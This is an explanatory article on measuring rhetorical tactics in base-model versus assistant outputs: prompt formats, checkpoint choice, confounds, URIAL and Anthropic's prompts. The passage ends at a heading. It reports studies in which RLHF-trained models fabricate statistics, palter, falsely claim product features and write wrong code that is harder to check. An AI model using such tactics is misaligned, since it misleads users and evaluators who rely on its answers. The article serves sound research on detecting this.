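# Making base model outputs comparable to assistant outputs when measuring rhetoric

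## Why a base model's text cannot be counted next to an assistant's

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT are base models that have been trained further, partly on human or AI judgements of which answers are better. This preference training may make models more persuasive when they are wrong. One way to check is to count the rhetorical tactics in a model's wrong answers from before and after the training, then compare the counts. This is difficult because a base model does not reliably produce answers.

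### One prompt, two models

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prompts two models with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, continues with George W. Bush, then adds that Jeb Bush was governor of Florida and that John McCain was a senator who later lost to Obama. It goes on to produce dated entries about an executive order and an internet gambling deadline, what looks like a search query about plant varieties, and a statement that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama 3.1 further, replies in two sentences that Bush was president and that he served from January 2001 to January 2009.

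Now suppose that somebody has a checklist of persuasive devices and has to score both texts. Tülu's reply is easy to score. With the Llama text it is not even clear where the answer ends. If it ends at "George W. Bush", there is no room in it for rhetoric. If it takes in the whole passage, the coder must decide whether the line about the executive order is an unsupported claim in favour of the answer or debris from a web page. Either decision yields a number, and neither number tells us much about how Llama 3.1 would defend an answer. (Both models name the right president, so neither text would enter a count of wrong answers. The difficulty with the form is the same.)

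### How an assistant acquires the habit of answering

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that marks the end of the text or the text reaches a length limit. A base model has learned this mostly from web pages, so it continues a text the way web pages tend to. Lambert notes that it may well respond to "What is the capital of France?" by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy. A list of quiz questions is a reasonable guess at what follows such a sentence.

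Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the next step. Trainers show the model example instructions with good answers. They keep the same next-token objective but leave the instruction's tokens out of the score, so the model learns to write answers rather than instructions. Lambert includes an exercise that trains a small base model, OLMo 2 1B, on human-written examples and prints its replies to some fixed prompts every 50 steps. At step 0 the model rambles, repeats the prompt and emits garbled role labels. After a few hundred steps, and before any training on which of two answers is better, it gives concise answers and stops.

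Preference training starts from such comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known method, trainers first fit a reward model that gives each answer a score r. The probability that the chosen answer beats the rejected one is modelled as σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards answers with high scores. Unlike SFT, which pushes the model towards one particular answer token by token, RLHF rewards whole answers for whatever wins comparisons. If the judges are swayed by a confident tone or an invented statistic, answers that contain them can win too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) bases its hypothesis on the idea that a reward model that learns from people susceptible to rhetoric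 may well inherit that weakness.

Tülu 3 went through SFT, preference training and then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. So the contrast between the two texts about 2006 combines the effects of at least three kinds of training.

The chat template causes most of the trouble for measurement. It is the fixed layout into which trainers put all their question-and-answer data. Special tokens mark where each message begins and ends, and a label gives its role: system (standing instructions), user or assistant. When somebody types a question to a chat model, software puts the question in the same layout and adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model still predicts the next token, but because an answer always followed that marker in its later training, it now predicts an answer. Most base models have not been trained this way, so the marker does little to make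 them produce one.

### What base models do with a bare question

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists four things base models do when given only an instruction: they repeat the question, make up further questions, add context related to the question, or answer it in a way people do not like, for instance incoherently or without much useful information. Only the last gives a coder an answer to work on.

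The list dates from 2023, and it applies to some newer base models much more than to others. For *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues gave six base models 500 mathematics questions without a template and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response tried to answer the question or only continued the text. The Qwen2.5 models tried to answer every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base tried least often, but it and the Llama model tried more often when a template presented the question as part of a conversation between a user and an assistant. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers included questions joined to their answers in the pretraining data, which would mean that these base models are already partly trained as assistants.

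In the same experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks depended heavily on the prompt format, even though its weights stayed fixed. It averaged 38.2% when given the bare question, 23.8% when four worked examples came first, and 0.0% under the conversation template that had helped the other models. These figures measure accuracy, not rhetoric, but a change of format that affects accuracy this much probably affects the wording of the answers too.

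Lin and colleagues studied the same point by taking answers that Llama-2-7b-chat had written and checking, at every token, what the base model would have chosen after the same preceding text. Across 1,000 examples, the chat model's token was the base model's top choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The models disagreed mostly on stylistic words such as "However" and "Thank", and the disagreements were larger near the start of an answer.

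This result shows less than it may seem to, because at each step the base model was given the chat model's own half-finished answer, and it might never have reached that point by itself. The result does support the claim that a good part of the visible gap on bare questions comes from the lack of a suitable beginning. A prompt can supply one, which is the idea behind URIAL, the prompt of written rules and restyled example answers that Lin and colleagues later built.

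### Rhetorical tactics in wrong answers

A rhetorical tactic here means a way of making an answer convincing, one that coders can mark as present or absent from written instructions. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives several usable definitions. Paltering is misleading people with literally true statements, as when an assistant says that a fund has historically shown strong returns but omits its high risk. Weasel words are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement, as in the remark that studies suggest a product may help in some cases. An unverified claim is one made without evidence or credible support.

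Wen and colleagues observed tactics of this sort in answers that were definitely wrong. Their models read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and wrote an argument for the choice. One question was about redirecting funds to open-access journals. The model before RLHF and the model after it both wrongly chose the answer that publishers would end up with more money. The earlier model reasoned loosely about savings and subscriptions. The later one fabricated statistics, with sums in billions of dollars, and presented them in what looked like quotations from economic studies. A human evaluator agreed with it and mentioned the statistics as a reason. In other wrong answers, the later model picked out convenient fragments of the passage or wrote a coherent argument around a subtle causal fallacy.

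Those two outputs are comparable because both are answers. The "before" model in that study had already gone through SFT on example answers and arguments, so it already produced the expected kind of text. A base model without any fine-tuning would have needed a prompt to do the same.

### The quantity to estimate

What researchers want from each model can be written as a conditional probability:

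p(m, f) = Pr(the answer contains the tactic | model m, prompt format f, the answer is valid and wrong)

Here m is the model's weights. The prompt format f is everything around the test question: rules, role labels, example answers with their number and order, and any opening words the researcher supplies for the answer. An answer is valid if it attempts the question, and wrong if it disagrees with the answer key. The probability averages over a fixed set of questions and over the randomness of sampling. Its estimate is the fraction of valid wrong answers that contain the tactic.

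Without the condition of validity, a comparison can show a difference between models that does not exist. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chat model and a base model each receive 500 questions, and that each appeals to unnamed experts in exactly 30% of its wrong answers. The chat model gives 200 wrong answers, 60 of them with the appeal. The base model gives 150 correct answers, 100 wrong ones (30 with the appeal), and 250 texts that only repeat the question or wander off topic. If a script marks everything that does not match the key as wrong, the base model's rate becomes 30 out of 350, or about 9%. Preference training then appears to have more than tripled the rate of these appeals, although the rate among actual wrong answers is the same for both models.

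Comparing only the models' wrong answers can also mislead. If one model gets more questions right, its remaining errors may come from harder questions, where arguments tend to look different anyway. Wen and colleagues had this problem with a related measure, the rate at which human evaluators accepted wrong answers, so they computed it only on questions both models got wrong.

### Two changes at once

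The most natural experiment uses each model in the setting that suits it. The chat model receives the question in its template, and the base model receives it after a few example questions and answers. The observed gap is then

p(preference-trained model, chat template) − p(base model, example prompt)

and both arguments of p differ between the two terms. This is the confound. The gap may come from training, from the format, or from some combination in which the format matters more to one model than to the other. With only these two measurements no statistical test can tell the possibilities apart, however many answers the researchers collect. Splitting the gap into its parts takes at least one further measurement, with one of the models in the other's format.

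Suppose the chat model cites unnamed studies in 40% of its wrong answers, and the base model does so in 15% when prompted with three plainly worded example answers. Training seems to have added 25 percentage points. Suppose someone then rewrites the three examples so that each mentions a study, and the base model's rate rises to 35%. The apparent effect of training shrinks to 5 points, even though neither model has changed.

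Published comparisons regularly run into this problem, though the two below don't measure rhetoric. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, gave instruction-tuned models a direct question, inside their chat template where one existed, and gave base models a statement to complete. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of written-out reasoning, describes an attempt to compare Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version. The method needed numbered steps, and only the instruction-tuned model produced them reliably, so the researchers concluded that a clean comparison was not possible.

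Giving both models the same prompt holds f fixed only nominally, because the format can be familiar to one model and unfamiliar to the other. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), a study of whether models keep track of what a character wrongly believes, deliberately used identical prompts for base and instruction-tuned models. The study then reran 21 of the instruction-tuned models with questions in their own templates, out of concern that the identical prompts had put them at a disadvantage.

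Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, went further and crossed the two factors. They compared 120 pairs of base and aligned models on how well each predicted 10,050 human decisions in bargaining and similar games. With every model in its native format, base models won the comparisons by 9.7 to 1. When both models in a pair received the same plain text the ratio was 5.0 to 1, and when both received the chat template it was 5.3 to 1. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the advantage lies in the weights and not in the format. That seems right about the direction, but the headline ratio fell by almost half once the format was equal, so the size of the result did depend on it. (A ratio of wins is a coarse measure, and their filters may have left different pairs in each condition.)

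Rhetoric is probably a harder case than the one Shapira and colleagues studied. They only had to read the probability of a word such as "accept" at one position, so no model had to write anything. Even so, when they replaced the structured prompt with natural language, the base models assigned so little probability to the permitted words that the results were unusable. A study of tactics needs whole paragraphs of argument from the base model, and the prompt can influence every sentence the coder reads.

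Besides the prompt, bias comes from the earlier choice of checkpoint (the saved version of the model that researchers treat as "before") and from the later counting.

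## Which checkpoint serves as the base model

Developers save several versions of a model's weights on the way from pretraining to a finished assistant. A researcher who needs a "before" model can pick the pretrained model, the model after SFT, or even a finished chat model before another round of preference training. Studies of misleading answers have made different choices, and "base" in a paper does not always mean a model that has only been pretrained.

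### Starting after supervised fine-tuning

Wen and colleagues made their own starting model for each of their two tasks. For question answering, they fine-tuned the pretrained LLaMA-2-7B to imitate answers and arguments from an earlier study of debate. For programming, they fine-tuned Deepseek-Coder-7B on the reference solutions in APPS, a collection of coding problems with unit tests. They then applied RLHF to both models using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. For question answering, they tried two reward models, one trained on human judgements of answers with their arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare replies from two chatbots. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

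RLHF barely improved correctness, but people accepted wrong outputs more often after it. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. With the task-specific reward model, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% before RLHF to 65.1% after it. With the Chatbot Arena reward model, it rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. Evaluators had ten minutes to judge each program, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

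These figures measure how people reacted. Wen and colleagues also read the arguments closely but did not count the tactics in them, and their observations complicate such a count. Both models made up evidence. The SFT model's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or unrelated to the answer it was defending, while evaluators found the RLHF model's inventions more convincing. The SFT model also contradicted itself, in one example defending answer A at the start and answer B at the end. After RLHF, the arguments for wrong answers were more consistent.

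So a checklist that records only whether an answer contains fabricated evidence might find little difference between these two models, although people reacted to them very differently. Coders would need a finer category, such as whether the invented evidence supports the chosen answer. Wen and colleagues did publish before-and-after counts, but for programs rather than arguments. After RLHF, incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, which made errors harder to find by reading.

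Using the SFT checkpoint as the base model avoids the problem of prompts, but the comparison then can't detect anything SFT itself taught. People write debate arguments to convince a judge, so a model that imitates them may pick up persuasive habits that the pretrained LLaMA-2-7B lacked. Those habits would appear in both the "before" and "after" outputs.

### A "base LLM" that already sounds like an assistant

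*Machine Bullshit* (Liang et al.) counts rhetorical tactics before and after RLHF. Its main test, Marketplace, has 1,200 scenarios set in a simulated online shop. The assistant gets a complete or partial list of features for three products. The customer sees only the prices and has to ask about the feature they need, such as an OLED screen. A language model, GPT-o3-mini, marked each response for paltering, weasel words, unverified claims and empty rhetoric, which is fluent language that adds no substance. Its agreement with human coders varied.

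Liang and colleagues repeated the count on two other sets. BullshitEval has 2,400 scenarios in which assistants in 100 roles, such as car seller or financial adviser, answer questions about what they are offering. Political Neutrality consists of prompts about rights, political opinions and conspiracy theories. All four tactics became more frequent on all three sets:

| Tactic | Marketplace | BullshitEval | Political Neutrality |
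|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | +39.8% | +9.4% | +6.1% |
| Weasel words | +26.8% | +9.9% | +9.8% |
| Paltering | +57.8% | +7.9% | +4.1% |
| Unverified claims | +55.6% | +9.4% | +4.2% |

Liang and colleagues do not specify whether these are percentage points or relative increases. If the starting rate were 10%, a relative increase of 57.8% would raise it to about 16%, while an increase of 57.8 points would raise it to about 68%. The figures are probably percentage points, because the accompanying charts plot shares of responses and a related result from the same shop shows similar changes. When a product lacked the feature the customer wanted, Llama-3-8b claimed that it had the feature in 11.8% of cases before RLHF and 67.9% after. When the list did not specify the feature, the rate of false assurance rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

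The tactic counts in that related result cover all responses, not only wrong ones, and RLHF made wrong responses far more common. The counts could therefore rise even if the model argued for wrong answers exactly as it did before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tactic appears in 60% of wrong responses and 10% of right ones, both before and after training. If the share of wrong responses grows from 20% to 70%, the tactic's overall frequency grows from 20% to 45%. This may explain some of the increase on Marketplace. The figures are good evidence that the trained assistant misleads customers more, but they are not estimates of p(m, f), which concerns only wrong answers.

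Liang and colleagues also estimated how much each tactic harmed the customer. They scored a purchase as −1 if the product lacked the required feature. If it had the feature, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so at most 1. Buying nothing scored 0. They then regressed this score on the four marks. With the other tactics held fixed, paltering was associated with a score 0.49 lower before RLHF and 0.89 lower after, while the reduction for unverified claims hardly changed (0.58 and 0.53). The same paltering mark was therefore associated with much worse decisions after training, which fits what Wen and colleagues observed about fabricated evidence.

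*Machine Bullshit* calls the starting model the "base LLM". Its RLHF models came from an earlier paper, *RLHS*, in which Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B on preferences between pairs of conversations with chatbots. (Llama-3.1-70B played the customer and stated the preferences, so the human feedback was simulated.) Meta released Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B in both pretrained and chat versions, and Liang and colleagues do not specify which they used. They describe SFT as the usual first stage of alignment but mention no SFT data of their own.

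The outputs suggest that the checkpoint is a chat model. In one published sample, a customer asks Llama-2-7b, before any RLHF by Liang and colleagues, which of three televisions has an OLED display. The model replies that it is happy to help, correctly reports that two listings give no panel type and the third is LED, and offers to look for other options. The sample is not decisive because the prompt already described the assistant's role and included a greeting in its voice, and a pretrained model might have continued in the same way.

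A privacy test in *RLHS* provides a better clue. The unmodified Llama-3-8b refused 62% of requests for private information. Pretrained models seldom refuse anything, so this rate fits a chat model better, unless the scoring counted irrelevant text as refusal.

If the starting models were chat models, Meta had already put them through SFT and preference training. The increases in the table would then show the effect of further training on what pleases a simulated shopper. This would also help explain why the increases outside Marketplace are smaller, between about a fourteenth and just over a third of those on it. Nobody could then use the figures to estimate how rhetoric changes between a pretrained model and an ordinary assistant.

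### What each pair of checkpoints isolates

Call the pretrained model m₀, the model after SFT m₁ and the preference-trained model m₂. If all three receive the same prompt format f, the total change in a tactic's frequency splits into two parts:

p(m₂, f) − p(m₀, f) = [p(m₁, f) − p(m₀, f)] + [p(m₂, f) − p(m₁, f)]

The first bracket is the effect of SFT and the second is the effect of preference training. They can have opposite signs. Suppose a tactic appears in 15% of the pretrained model's wrong answers, 45% of the SFT model's and 40% of the final model's (invented numbers again). Someone who compares only the pretrained and final models sees a rise of 25 points and may blame preference training, which lowered the rate by 5 points.

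As in a comparison of two models, the safest course is to use only questions that all three got wrong.

Comparing m₁ with m₂ is the most direct test of the hypothesis that human or AI judges reward convincing errors. Both models accept the same chat template, which removes much of the prompt problem. However, developers often build SFT data from the answers of other chatbots that have already had preference training. A model trained on those answers may learn their rhetoric, which would then look like an effect of SFT even though it came from another model's preference training.

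Comparing m₀ with m₁ shows the effect of SFT, but this effect includes learning to answer at all. Only the pretrained model needs a prompt to help it answer, so the comparison again fully confounds training with format. The comparison between m₀ and m₂, the pair most people mean by "base model" and "assistant", is just as confounded.

*The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) compares these two ends in a small test. Freeburg had Llama 3.1 8B and its instruction-tuned version write essays on ten topics, then counted headings, bullet points, bold text and numbered lists. The base model produced 28 of these features in 8,186 words (about 3.4 per 1,000 words), and the instruct model produced 5 in 9,241 (about 0.5 per 1,000).

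The direction is surprising because people tend to associate this formatting with chatbots. A base model picks up stylistic patterns from the web pages it was trained on, and later training can remove them, so it isn't safe to assume that base model output is plain and that later training only adds style.

The measurement is weak. One or two pages full of lists could account for most of the 28 features. Freeburg ran the models compressed to roughly four bits per weight and tested this contrast in only one model family. In Freeburg's main experiment, the same instruct model produced 1.91 features per 1,000 words, about three and a half times as many as in this test, so the rate depends heavily on the set-up. Freeburg labels the models "pre-RLHF" and "post-RLHF", but they also differ in SFT, and the test cannot separate the effects of SFT and RLHF.

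Researchers can avoid using the pretrained model by training two models from the same starting point with different rewards. Wen and colleagues did this as a check, rewarding one model for human approval and the other for actual correctness. The model rewarded for correctness misled evaluators far less often when it was wrong. Since both models had the same starting point, the flawed reward probably caused the difference, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

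Liang and colleagues used a similar contrast in *RLHS*. One version of the simulated customer chose between two shops right after the conversations, while the other first learned whether the product it had bought met its requirement. With PPO on Llama-2-7b, the customer's average score was −0.71 after training on immediate preferences and +0.18 after training on preferences given once the outcome was known.

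In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The model trained on immediate preferences recommended one for $1,010 and claimed that it had 8K, although the listing gave no resolution. The model trained with known outcomes recommended a $1,438 television that did have 8K. But when asked about dishwashers with adjustable racks, a model trained with known outcomes presented a $950 machine as the only suitable one and left out another at $770.

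This design needs no special prompt for a base model because both trained models take the same input. It can show that one kind of feedback produces more misleading answers than another, but not how much either model differs from the pretrained one.

Researchers can study the full sequence without training every model themselves, because the Allen Institute for AI has released separate checkpoints of Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 after SFT, after preference training and after the final reinforcement learning. They can use these checkpoints to estimate both brackets of the equation and to separate the effect of the last stage, which rewards checkable answers, from that of preference training.

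### Pretrained models that have already seen instructions

Some developers put instructions and answers into the pretraining data, so m₀ isn't the same kind of thing in every model family, although everything so far has assumed it is. In *From Geometry to Behavior*, Xu (2026) studied what this might do to one rhetorical habit, explaining things by analogy, in seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models: three sizes of Gemma-2, three of Qwen-2.5, and Llama-3.1-8B. According to Xu, Gemma-2's developers kept instruction data out of pretraining, while Qwen-2.5's developers included it, especially towards the end.

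Xu looked for the habit inside the models. As a language model processes text, each layer reads and updates a long list of numbers, known as the residual stream. Xu took 600 concepts from questions on Reddit and gave each model two kinds of prompt about them, one asking for a technical explanation and one asking for an analogy. At the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, Xu recorded the residual stream and subtracted one average from the other:

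v = mean(analogy prompts) − mean(technical prompts)

This gives one vector v per layer. To test whether v affects behaviour, Xu gave the model a technical prompt and added α·v to the residual stream as it wrote, where α sets the strength. At high strengths, the original vector could make a model repeat "imagine" over and over, so Xu removed the part of v that pointed towards such words. In the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, the cleaned vector raised the quality of analogies, as rated by another language model, from 2.74 to 3.53 on a five-point scale, while random vectors of the same length had no effect.

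The base models responded very differently. Xu combined the scores for analogy, fluency and following the instruction into a harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply. At the best layer, the Gemma-2 base models reached only 1.36 to 1.88, against 3.52 to 3.90 for their instruction-tuned versions. Llama's base model reached 2.35, against 3.12 for its tuned version. The Qwen-2.5 base models reached 2.57 to 3.05, close to the 3.14 to 3.23 of their tuned versions. Xu concludes that the direction for analogies exists in every base model, and that the more instruction data a model has seen, the more easily the direction can influence its output.

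The scores show that these "base" models behave very differently, but what they show about analogy is less clear. The Gemma-2 base models scored about 1.2 out of 5 for following instructions whatever Xu did. If one of them had scored 4 for fluency and 4 for its analogy, its harmonic mean would still have been only 2.25. The low totals may therefore reflect the familiar failure to answer the question rather than a lack of access to a rhetorical habit. Xu acknowledges that the experiment cannot fully separate the two.

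For geometric evidence, Xu compares the vectors of each base model and its tuned version by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The similarity is 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen-2.5 and 0.37 to 0.66 for Gemma-2. At first glance, instruction tuning seems to have left Qwen's direction almost intact and changed Gemma's substantially.

But each of these figures is the highest among all pairings of a layer in one model with a layer in the other, and the largest Qwen model has 4,096 such pairings. At the same layer in both models, chosen because steering worked best there in the tuned version, the similarity is 0.17 to 0.46 for Qwen and 0.31 to 0.55 for Gemma, so the contrast disappears and, if anything, reverses.

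Llama-3.1 does not fit well either. Its highest similarity is 0.30, lower than that of every Gemma model, although Xu places it between the other two families. Xu also lists both Llama-3.1 and Gemma as pretrained without instruction data, so exposure to instructions does not explain why the Llama-3.1 base model did better than the Gemma base models.

The simpler claim that a Qwen-2.5 base model is already partway to being an assistant still holds, and it agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that Qwen-2.5 base models tried to answer every bare question. A before-and-after study that uses Qwen-2.5 therefore probably starts later in the process than one that uses Gemma-2. If it finds a smaller change in some tactic, the later training may have added little, or the base model may have learned the tactic from instruction data before the study's "before" measurement. The size of the change doesn't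 show which explanation is right. Researchers would have to look at the pretraining data, which most developers don't release. OLMo 2 is again a convenient choice, because the Allen Institute publishes its pretraining data along with the checkpoints.

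## Prompts that make a base model answer questions

When a study uses a pretrained model, the prompt has to supply what later training would have put into the weights. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, illustrates this with a list of numbers. Given the numbers from 1 to 63 in order, a language model assigns a very high probability to 64 coming next. A model fine-tuned on that list would not assign a high probability to 64 at the start of a new text, although it would continue the list if the text began by counting. Fine-tuning changes the probabilities the model assigns to texts in general, P(X). A prompt C leaves P(X) unchanged, and the model's output depends on the probability of a text given that prompt, P(X | C). If C contains questions followed by answers and ends with a new question,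 the most likely continuation is an answer.

Prompts range from a pair of labels to 4,600 words of invented conversation. Longer prompts make the model answer more reliably, but they also let the researcher's choices shape more of what the answers look like.

### A template without examples

The smallest prompt that Lin and colleagues tried is called "zero-shot" because it contains no example answers. It puts the question between triple backticks under the label "# Query:", then ends with the label "# Answer:" and an opening set of backticks, so the model starts writing where an answer would start. Many web pages use headings like these, with matching text underneath. The model can end its answer by closing the backticks.

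How a base model continues a prompt depends heavily on the prompt's last few characters. The bargaining prompts of Shapira and colleagues normally ended partway through a JSON pattern (JSON is a data format with named fields). When the prompts had an unstructured ending instead, the base models' total probability for the permitted decisions fell from about 90% to below 10%. A prompt meant to produce a paragraph of argument also needs an ending that signals what should come next.

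The template marks where an answer begins but doesn't specify its length, its style or what comes after it. Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025), in *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*, gave base models an instruction and a field for the answer, then looked for two severe failures: outputs that reached the limit of 2,048 tokens, and unrequested computer code. In English, 23.75% of the outputs from Llama 3.2 1B and 37.00% of those from EuroLLM 1.7B had one of these faults, mostly the unrequested code. These are very small models, but the larger EuroLLM 9B still failed in 19.10% of cases when the instructions were in French.

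### A few plain example answers

The next step is to put a few questions with answers before the test question. Lin and colleagues call this vanilla in-context learning, and they use answers in a basic style. For example, the answer to a question about common types of renewable energy might just be a list that starts "Solar energy, wind energy". The model can infer from a few such pairs that each question gets one answer and that the answer addresses the question. This removes much of the repetition and wandering.

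After answering, the model tends to write another question, because a question followed every earlier answer. Researchers therefore need a stopping rule, and a common one ends the output as soon as the model writes the label that introduces a question. Without a stopping rule, a coder would receive the answer to the test question followed by several answers to questions the model had made up.

A less obvious drawback of plain examples is that the model copies their brevity, which lowers the count of rhetoric. Asked whether people use only 10% of their brains, a base model might reply "Yes, about 10%." This answer is valid and wrong, so it belongs in the count, but it contains no argument. If most of the model's wrong answers look like this, its tactic frequencies will be close to zero, as they would be for almost any model that had learned to answer in five words. The researcher could write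 examples that give reasons, but there is no neutral way to write those reasons.

### Examples retrieved for each question

A researcher can choose the examples for each test question by looking up ones that resemble it. Han (2023), in *In-Context Alignment*, did this with the pretrained Llama-2-13B. Han's collection held 9,716 opening messages that people had written for an open-source assistant project, each with a reply from GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. For each test question, a search model found the most similar messages. Han placed them in the prompt with their replies, the closest match last, until they filled about 3,000 tokens, which held 9.4 examples on average.

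Han tested this on 300 prompts, with five responses to each, and had GPT-4 compare the responses with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The base model won 11.4% of comparisons when it received the prompt directly, 62.9% with randomly chosen examples and 78.4% with retrieved ones. Meta's chat version of the same model won 84.1%. So about three-quarters of the improvement came from adding examples, and the rest from choosing relevant ones.

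Choosing examples by relevance can also make the model inconsistent. When Han asked for a brutal roast with swearing, the base model sometimes declined politely and sometimes produced a stream of insults. Han looked up the five examples closest to this request. ChatGPT had refused two of them, a dirty joke and a request to curse somebody, and had answered the other three normally. Han suspects this mixture caused the inconsistency. That seems plausible, but Han did not test it by removing the refusals.

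Retrieval has two serious disadvantages for measuring rhetoric. First, the prompt format f is no longer constant, because each question comes with its own examples. If the model appeals to experts more often on medical questions, the reason may be the subject, or that the retrieved medical answers mentioned doctors. Second, GPT-3.5-turbo had already been through preference training, and a base model given nine of its answers in the prompt may copy their rhetoric. SFT data written by chatbots has the same problem.

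### URIAL

Lin and colleagues went back to constant examples, but rewrote the example answers in the style of an assistant and added a set of rules. They had noticed that people often disliked the answers that plain examples produced, even when the facts were right, and that ChatGPT's answers were better structured, more engaging and more polite. Their token-by-token comparison of base and chat models had also suggested that the main difference was in stylistic words. The standard version of their prompt, URIAL, has three examples and takes up 1,011 tokens, or 671 words.

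The URIAL prompt begins with rules that Lin and colleagues adapted from instructions for Llama-2-chat. The rules describe the text as a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant and explain the two labels. Answers should be helpful, honest, well structured, detailed and engaging in tone. They must not contain anything "fake", harmful or illegal, and the assistant may decline controversial topics. The ban on fake content complicates a study of rhetoric because fabricated evidence is one of the tactics that Wen and colleagues observed after RLHF. A base model prompted with URIAL has been told not to fabricate, but a chat model may not have been, depending on its system message.

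The examples follow a recipe. An answer opens by greeting the user and affirming or rephrasing the question. It then lists its points, each with a number, a short topic, a colon and some detail. It closes with a summary or reminder, any disclaimer that the subject calls for, and often an offer of further help. The three questions are:

- how to torture a friend who stole money. The answer sympathises, declines, suggests talking to somebody or reporting the crime, and warns that violence has consequences. It has no list;
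- how a detective can get a suspect to confess without violating the suspect's rights. The answer lists six techniques, from building rapport to silence, and adds a reminder about the law;
- what the common types of renewable energy are. The answer lists five, with a sentence or more on each, and ends with a summary.

The renewable energy answer makes two statements without supporting them. It states that solar panels produce electricity without pollution or damage to the environment, and it closes by calling the five sources "our best hope" for sustainable consumption. By the definitions in *Machine Bullshit*, the first looks like an unverified claim, and the second might count as empty rhetoric. A base model reads both just before it answers the test question.

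The table shows the question about brains in three of these formats. Slashes stand for line breaks, and square brackets mark omitted text. The table also leaves out the backticks around questions and answers.

| Format | What the base model receives |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot template | # Query: / Do people use only 10% of their brains? / # Answer: |
| Retrieved examples, in Han's wording | Question: [a similar question] / Here's an example answer: [ChatGPT's reply] / [about eight more pairs] / Question: Do people use only 10% of their brains? / Here's an example answer: |
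| URIAL | # Instruction / [the rules] / # Query: [torturing a friend] / # Answer: [a polite refusal] / [the detective and renewable energy examples] / # Query: Do people use only 10% of their brains? / # Answer: |

The name "URIAL" now refers to several prompts. In its public code repository, AI2 (the Allen Institute for AI) lists the paper's three-example prompt, inst_1k, among the previous versions and suggests two others of about the same length, also with three examples. It describes inst_1k_v4 as safer and inst_1k_v4.help as having no refusal. If a study reports only that it used URIAL, readers can't tell whether the prompt contained a refusal, which could change how many questions the model attempts and how many disclaimers it adds to its answers. Giving the file name would make this clear.

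### Anthropic's 14 conversations

Two years before URIAL, Askell and colleagues prompted Anthropic's base models with 14 fictional conversations between a human and an AI assistant. Two of the researchers wrote the conversations ad hoc, before they had built any tests. The GitHub user jareddk posted the full text, which opens with a paragraph describing the assistant as helpful, polite, honest, "humble-but-knowledgeable" and open about being unsure of an answer. The conversations follow, separated by dashed lines, with the speakers labelled "Human" and "Assistant". Most have several exchanges. The software stops the model when it writes "Human:", since that label marks the end of the assistant's turn.

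The assistant in these conversations behaves very differently from the one in URIAL. When somebody asks about the June 1996 election in Bangladesh, it first recommends Google or Wikipedia, because its memory is hazy and it does not want to mislead. When pressed, it says which party won and how many seats it took, but puts question marks after the statements and asks the person to check them. It gives a poem by Yeats with a warning that it may have misremembered the text. When asked whether salting pasta water matters if there will be sauce, it says it isn't sure and suggests a taste test. It asks a lot of questions back and rarely writes lists.

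Both prompts make a base model behave like an assistant. But if the model wrongly believes that people use 10% of their brains, URIAL encourages it to affirm the question cheerfully and list supporting points, while Anthropic's prompt encourages it to say that it thinks so and that the person should look it up. A coder might find unverified claims in the first answer and weasel words in the second. (This is a guess from the wording of the prompts. Nobody seems to have run the two side by side and counted.)

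Examples can also influence behaviour that none of them demonstrates. Anthropic's prompt has no conversation in which the assistant refuses to help with something dangerous, yet Askell and colleagues often saw the prompted models avoid harmful behaviour. The prompted models also produced less toxic language when continuing ordinary text, as measured by an automatic detector, and for the larger models the reduction was substantial even when the opening text was toxic. Askell and colleagues think the models avoid harm because of the "personality" that the prompt gives them. If they are right, a prompt could still affect how often a model uses a tactic even after that tactic is removed from the example answers.

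The prompt works poorly with small models. It lowered their scores on two sets of Python problems, but raised the scores of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. At 4,600 words, it is also too long for Llama-2, which accepts at most 4,096 tokens. A version with only one conversation fits easily, but people who chatted with the models seemed to like it less. Askell and colleagues left out a comparison with no prompt because a model without one would be very unlikely to keep to the dialogue format or stop when its turn was over.

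They also wanted an assistant that is honest about what it can do, and worried that a prompted model would only sound honest. It might, for instance, imply that it could book a flight. Hedging may be imitated in the same way, since a model that copies "please double check" from its examples may do so whether or not it is likely to be wrong.

### How the prompts score

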